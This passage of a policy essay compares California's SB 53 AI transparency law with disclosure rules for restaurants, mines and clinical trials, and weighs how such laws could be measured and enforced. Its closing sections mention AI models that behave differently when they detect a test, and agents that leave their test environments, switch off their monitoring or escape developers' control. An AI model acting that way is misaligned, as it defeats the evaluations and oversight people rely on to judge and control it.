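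Restaurant hygiene scores in Los Angeles were comparable because inspectors applied the same deductions to every restaurant, such as five points for food at the wrong temperature and three for evidence of cockroaches. Frontier AI developers choose their own tests and danger thresholds, so one company's "High" risk may be another's "moderate". Bommasani and colleagues describe current evaluation methods as "nascent and ad hoc". xAI made comparison even harder in June 2026 by removing its numerical limits.

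Legislators could make developers' disclosures easier to compare without deciding how safe a model must be. For example, they could require each developer to report how many days outside testers had with a model, whether those testers could see its chain of thought, and how many times the company lost control of an agent during testing. But a poor measure would lead companies to work on what is easy to improve instead of what is important. Models will also be harder to score than restaurant kitchens, which New York's inspectors could not score consistently.

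**An audience able to act.** A diner who sees a C hygiene grade can walk to the next restaurant, but catastrophic risk gives AI companies' customers less reason to switch. In the mine study, however, shareholders sold even though they were not at risk underground themselves. They may have expected fines and closures, or disliked owning shares in dangerous mines. Shareholders in Google, Meta or Microsoft could respond in the same way if a law required companies to disclose serious incidents.

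By contrast, investors will not be able to tell from SB 53's anonymised incident totals which company to avoid. A rule modelled on the mining law would require each listed developer to report serious incidents in its own financial filings within days. Unlike the mining law, it would also have to keep details of security flaws confidential.

The mining and restaurant laws mainly required publication of findings from government inspectors who were already visiting, and made little use of what companies said about themselves. California has started by publishing AI companies' own accounts, without inspections to check them. In Los Angeles, most of the improvement in restaurant scores came with an official grade, even when posting it was voluntary. If this pattern held for AI, state inspection with voluntary publication might achieve more than compulsory publication without inspection.

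A less expensive improvement could be a register of AI models like the one for clinical trials. Sponsors have to register most trials near the start, so researchers could see which results were missing and calculate how many sponsors broke the law. California has no register of models above SB 53's computation threshold, so outsiders can't count missing transparency reports. The state could create one without asking companies to publish anything about how their models work.

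A company that failed to file accounts lost its place on the Bulletin Board, without the SEC having to win a lawsuit. This penalty was serious and almost automatic, yet most of the companies that had not previously filed accepted it. The nearest equivalent in AI law is the EU's power to restrict a model's access to the market, but the Commission would have to decide to use it.

A large fine has little effect if nobody expects to pay it. A sponsor that reports a clinical trial a year late could be fined $3.65 million, at $10,000 a day, which is more than three times SB 53's maximum for one violation. Most sponsors still missed the deadline. SB 53 has gone eleven months without a public case, too short a time to call it unenforced. But the trials law had been in force for more than a decade when DeVito and colleagues found that nobody had paid a fine, so AI developers might not assume that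 enforcement will eventually come.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The natural experiments all covered many more firms than a study of AI frameworks can. Bushee and Leuz followed thousands of companies, and Jin and Leslie followed more than 13,000 restaurants, so an unusual decision at one firm hardly affected the average. With only a dozen or so AI frameworks to compare, one company's rewrite can change the average, as Meta's did in Zhu's data.

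The dispute over restaurant grades shows that even a large study can go wrong if its comparison group is poor. Ho and colleagues found the mistake because Orange County had the same salmonella outbreak but did not adopt grades. Frontier AI has no similar comparison group, because the developers not covered by the American laws are mostly smaller or based in China. If AI incidents become rarer after 2026, it will be hard to separate the effect of the laws from that of the security work that companies did after the Hugging Face attack.

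Measurement is a more basic problem than companies' failure to agree on a standard format. Los Angeles inspectors arrived at random times, and staff could not make a dirty kitchen pass for a clean one just by recognising the inspector. An AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, so companies' scores on a standard test could be comparable but all misleading. Tests may also go out of date quickly, because a new model may have dangerous abilities that last year's tests did not cover, whereas a mine's hazards change little from year to year.

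The most serious limit is that even the best evidence from other industries concerns ordinary harm, while SB 53 is meant to prevent catastrophes. Christensen and colleagues could detect a 13% fall in injuries because miners are injured often. They could not have detected a similar fall in disasters on the scale of Upper Big Branch, because the United States had only five mining disasters between 2000 and 2014.

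Suppose serious AI incidents happen independently at an average of ten a year, and a law prevents 13% of them, as in the mines. By a rough calculation, a researcher would need almost 90 years of data from before the law and another 90 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual level of statistical significance. For catastrophes that might happen once in several decades, or never, there is no realistic prospect of detecting a change this way.

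Mining regulators avoid some of this difficulty by recording violations and near-disasters as well as deaths. AI regulators could do the same with less serious events, such as an agent leaving its test environment or switching off its monitoring. OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, so there would probably be enough of these events to count. They would be a useful guide only if the companies that reduce them also reduce the risk of catastrophe, which nobody has yet shown. SB 53's reporting thresholds exclude most of them, so California's annual reports will contain little of the data researchers would need to test this.
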